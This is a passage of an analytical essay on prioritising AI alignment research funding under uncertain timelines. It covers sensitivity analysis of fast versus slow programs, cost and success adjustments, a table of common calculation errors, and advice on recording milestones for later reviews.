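| Chance that trends break | 15%, 45% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Slow program's length | 7 years, 15 years | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Speed of alignment research if trends continue | 1, 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Hazard if trends break | 0.015, 0.06 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Hazard if trends continue | 0.25, 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Handoff fraction | 0, 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Chance of a pause if trends continue | 0%, 60% | 2.2 | 2.7 |

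The order depends on the ranges, so a funder should choose the ranges before seeing the results. The hazard if trends continue, which is what AI news is mostly about, ranks fifth. Halving or doubling this hazard lowers the multiplier. Halving does so because a lower hazard raises the slow program's chance of finishing in time by a larger proportion than the fast program's. Doubling does so because a very high hazard reduces the fast program's chance, while the slow program's chance can't fall much further.

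Changing one input at a time from the center never tests cases where several inputs are extreme together, which is a serious weakness. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) represents the possible inputs as a cube, with those cases in the corners. All the tested points lie within a sphere inside the cube. That sphere fills less than 4 percent of the cube for the seven inputs above, and only 0.25 percent for ten inputs.

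Changing three of the inputs together moves the multiplier more than changing them one at a time, which gave a range of 1.9 to 3.6. If the chance that trends break is 15 percent, the hazard after a break is 0.06 and the slow program needs 15 years, the multiplier is 7.0. With all three inputs at the opposite ends of their ranges, it is 1.5.

Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying all the inputs at once, for instance by drawing each one at random in every run of a simulation. We can then rank the inputs by how much the variation in the result would shrink, on average, if we knew each one exactly. They suspect that some modelers avoid varying everything at once because an honest range of results may be inconveniently wide.

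### Chance of success and cost

The multipliers so far assume that the programs cost the same and are equally likely to succeed if the deadline never comes. If not, the full multiplier is

(fast program's chance / slow program's chance) × (p_F / p_S) × (c_S / c_F),

where p is a program's chance of ever succeeding, c is its cost, and the letters F and S stand for fast and slow. In the central case, the first factor is 2.5. If the fast program has an 80 percent chance of ever succeeding, the slow program has 40 percent, and the slow program costs twice as much, the multiplier is 2.5 × 2 × 2, or 10. This assumes that a program that could never have succeeded also leaves nothing worth handing off.

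Doubt about p_S can outweigh every input in the sensitivity table. If p_S could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the multiplier varies by a factor of four even with the timing inputs held fixed. A funder with a week to spend on the estimate might learn more by asking mathematicians whether the central problem has a solution than by reading another timelines forecast.

If both programs cost the same per year, the slow one's full budget is four times as large, but spending stops if the deadline arrives first. Under the running hazard, the funder expects to pay for 4.3 years of the slow program and 2.0 of the fast one, so the cost ratio is 2.2. This raises the original multiplier from 4.5 to about 10, whereas using the full budgets would raise it to 18. The lower ratio applies only if the funder pays year by year and can use the unspent money for something else.

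A program may also go ahead without the grant. In a post on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt stresses comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. Suppose one grant shortens the slow program from 12 years to 10, and another shortens the fast program from 3 years to 2.5. Under the running hazard, the first grant raises the slow program's chance of finishing in time by 4.5 percentage points, and the second raises the fast program's by 5.8. The break-even multiplier for the two grants is only 1.3, though saving two years probably costs more than saving six months.

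Researchers also tend to underestimate how long their projects take. HM Treasury tells officials to measure how far off past estimates for similar projects were, then lengthen the new estimate accordingly. If both programs take 50 percent longer than planned, the fast one takes 3.75 years and the slow one 15, and the original multiplier more than doubles, from 4.5 to 9.5. Applying the same percentage correction to both programs therefore changes how they compare. If the 10-year estimate already accounts for past overruns, another correction would count them twice.

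### If no near-term approach can work

Some people defend slow programs without estimating the multiplier. They argue that if no approach that could finish soon would reduce the risk, researchers should work on long programs even if those will probably finish too late. Under this premise the fast program is worth nothing, so the slow program is the better choice if it has any chance of finishing in time.

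The logic is sound, but the premise has to be nearly certain. Suppose the slow program has a 40 percent chance of ever succeeding, and the two programs cost the same and would be equally valuable if they succeeded. Under the running hazard, the slow program is the better choice only if the fast program's chance of ever succeeding is below 9 percent. In the central case, the threshold is 16 percent. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the value of the slow program's success, so if that success were worth five times as much, they would be 45 and 80 percent.

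The argument holds only if quick methods achieve nothing, and it is hard to be that confident about approaches that few people have tried. Chen and colleagues' experiment has already shown that some quick work improves current models. There is more doubt about whether the improvement would hold for superintelligence. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. But a method could fall short of that standard and still reduce the risk.

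The premise also counts somewhat against the slow program. If every quick approach fails, alignment is probably harder than people thought, so the slow program may need more than 10 years or may never succeed. If it needed 20 years, its chance of finishing in time would be 2 percent, even if it were certain to succeed eventually. That is still better than no chance, but it is enough reason to choose the slow program only if research is the only option.

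A commenter on *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* thought MIRI's public pessimism was meant to make people look beyond research programs that seemed doomed. The commenter also believed MIRI had considered trying to slow AI and had judged it practically impossible, since governments had failed even to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In contrast, a reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought governance was much more tractable than technical alignment and could prevent a catastrophe by itself.

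If the premise is true, policy work and slow research can make each other more useful. Raising the chance of a ten-year pause by 10 percentage points would add almost 9 points to the slow program's original 13.5 percent chance of finishing in time. The same pause would only postpone the problem if there were no long program to finish.

### Errors and their symptoms

Each of these mistakes can change the result without making the calculation look wrong.

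| Error | Symptom | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing medians | The answer is "in time" or "too late" instead of a probability | The slow program's chance becomes 0 instead of 13.5% |
| Discounting for lateness twice | The calculation contains both a survival probability and a high discount rate | The multiplier rises from 4.5 to 20 |
| Counting AI help for alignment but not for capabilities | Assuming stronger AI always helps the program and never moves the deadline | If AI doubles the speed of both, the multiplier appears to be 2.1 instead of 4.5 |
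| Treating a conditional forecast as unconditional | The forecast assumes no slowdown, but the calculation never mentions one | Ignoring a 30% chance of a two-year pause lowers the fast program's chance from 70% to 61% |
| Hiding a bonus for influence | The probabilities don't match any forecast the funder would state openly | Doubling the weight on a short wait raises the mixture's multiplier from 2.1 to 2.9 |
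| Averaging multipliers | Dividing the slow program's chance by the fast one's, then averaging, gives a different answer | If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the multiplier appears to be 5.8 instead of 3.0 |

Drug companies risk a version of the second error when they value an unfinished drug. *Pharmaceutical Asset Valuation When to Use NPV vs rNPV* (2018), a guide from the consultancy Alacrita, describes two ways to account for the risk that the drug fails. One uses a high discount rate. The other multiplies each payment by the probability of reaching that stage, then uses a lower rate to account for the time value of money and commercial risk. Either can give a reasonable answer, but combining the high rate with the probabilities counts the risk of failure twice.

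Double counting can be small and hard to see. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when valuing future benefits. Anyone who uses that allowance and also multiplies by S(t) may count an AI catastrophe twice. In the original example, an extra 1 percent a year would raise the multiplier from 4.5 to 4.8.

A bonus for influence is legitimate if the funder states it. Forethought's essay on broad timelines acknowledges that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late. But the size and even the direction of the bonus depend on who is acting. Forethought's note on leverage estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. It suggests that experienced researchers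 who can start immediately may still do more good in the early scenario, while funders may do more in the later one. Giving both groups the same bonus for short timelines would therefore be a mistake.

The remedy is to list each scenario's probability separately from the influence someone would have in it, and to report the multiplier with and without the adjustment. Readers who disagree about influence can still use the probabilities.

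The last error is to average the multipliers directly. Hazards of 0.1 and 0.3 give multipliers of 2.1 and 9.5, but these shouldn't count equally, because the programs are most valuable when the hazard is low. The correct method is to average each program's chance across the two hazards, which gives 63 percent for the fast program and 21 percent for the slow one, and then divide the first average by the second.

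### What to record for the next review

The estimate will need revision, probably soon. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model, but the project's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported little change and somewhat more confidence, then made a large revision in November, less than three months later. A funder who checked only once a year could have missed most of these changes.

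A useful record contains:

- the two events, the deadline forecast with its date and conditions, and every input with its range;
- the program's next few milestones, with a date and a probability for each;
- the number of years of work the researchers think remain;
- the dates of the next reviews, and any events that would bring one forward;
- the forecast that would justify stopping.

Milestones should come early. Under the running hazard, there is a 45 percent chance that the deadline arrives within three years, so a first test in year three would often come too late to be useful. With quarterly reviews, there is only a 5 percent chance that the deadline arrives between one review and the next.

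How much a missed milestone changes the estimated chance of success depends on the probabilities assigned to reaching it. Suppose the slow program has a 50 percent chance of ever succeeding. Suppose also that it has an 80 percent chance of reaching its first milestone on time if it will eventually succeed, and a 20 percent chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, missing the milestone lowers its chance of ever succeeding to 20 percent, which makes the break-even multiplier 2.5 times as large. Reaching the milestone on time raises the chance to 80 percent.

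If one approach misses a milestone while other approaches to the same theory are progressing, the funder might replace only the one that failed instead of stopping the whole program. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who divides a limited budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality to a problem of unknown difficulty. In that situation, a failure may come from a bad approach or a hard problem.

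Forecasts need the same kind of test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the preliminary figure was 75 percent. This comparison was possible only because Lifland and Kokotajlo had written down specific predictions. If a funder records what each scenario implies for the next year, they can later calculate how much the evidence should change the chance that trends break.

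The stopping forecast should be a probability, not a median date. If the funder values the slow program's success four times as much as the fast program's, the stopping point is where the multiplier reaches four. In the central case, this happens when the chance that trends break falls from 30 percent to about 12 percent. Evidence as strong as in the earlier mixture example would lower that chance to 12.5 percent, almost to the stopping point. The funder might require two consecutive reviews below the threshold to avoid closing a program over a forecast that soon reverses, but waiting for the second review loses time if the first forecast is right.

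At each review, the comparison should use only the work that remains. If the slow program is on schedule after five years and the deadline hasn't arrived, it has five years left. Its multiplier against a new 2.5-year program has then fallen from 4.5 to 1.6 under the running hazard. If the researchers still expect to need another ten years, the multiplier is still 4.5, and the five years already spent are no reason to continue.
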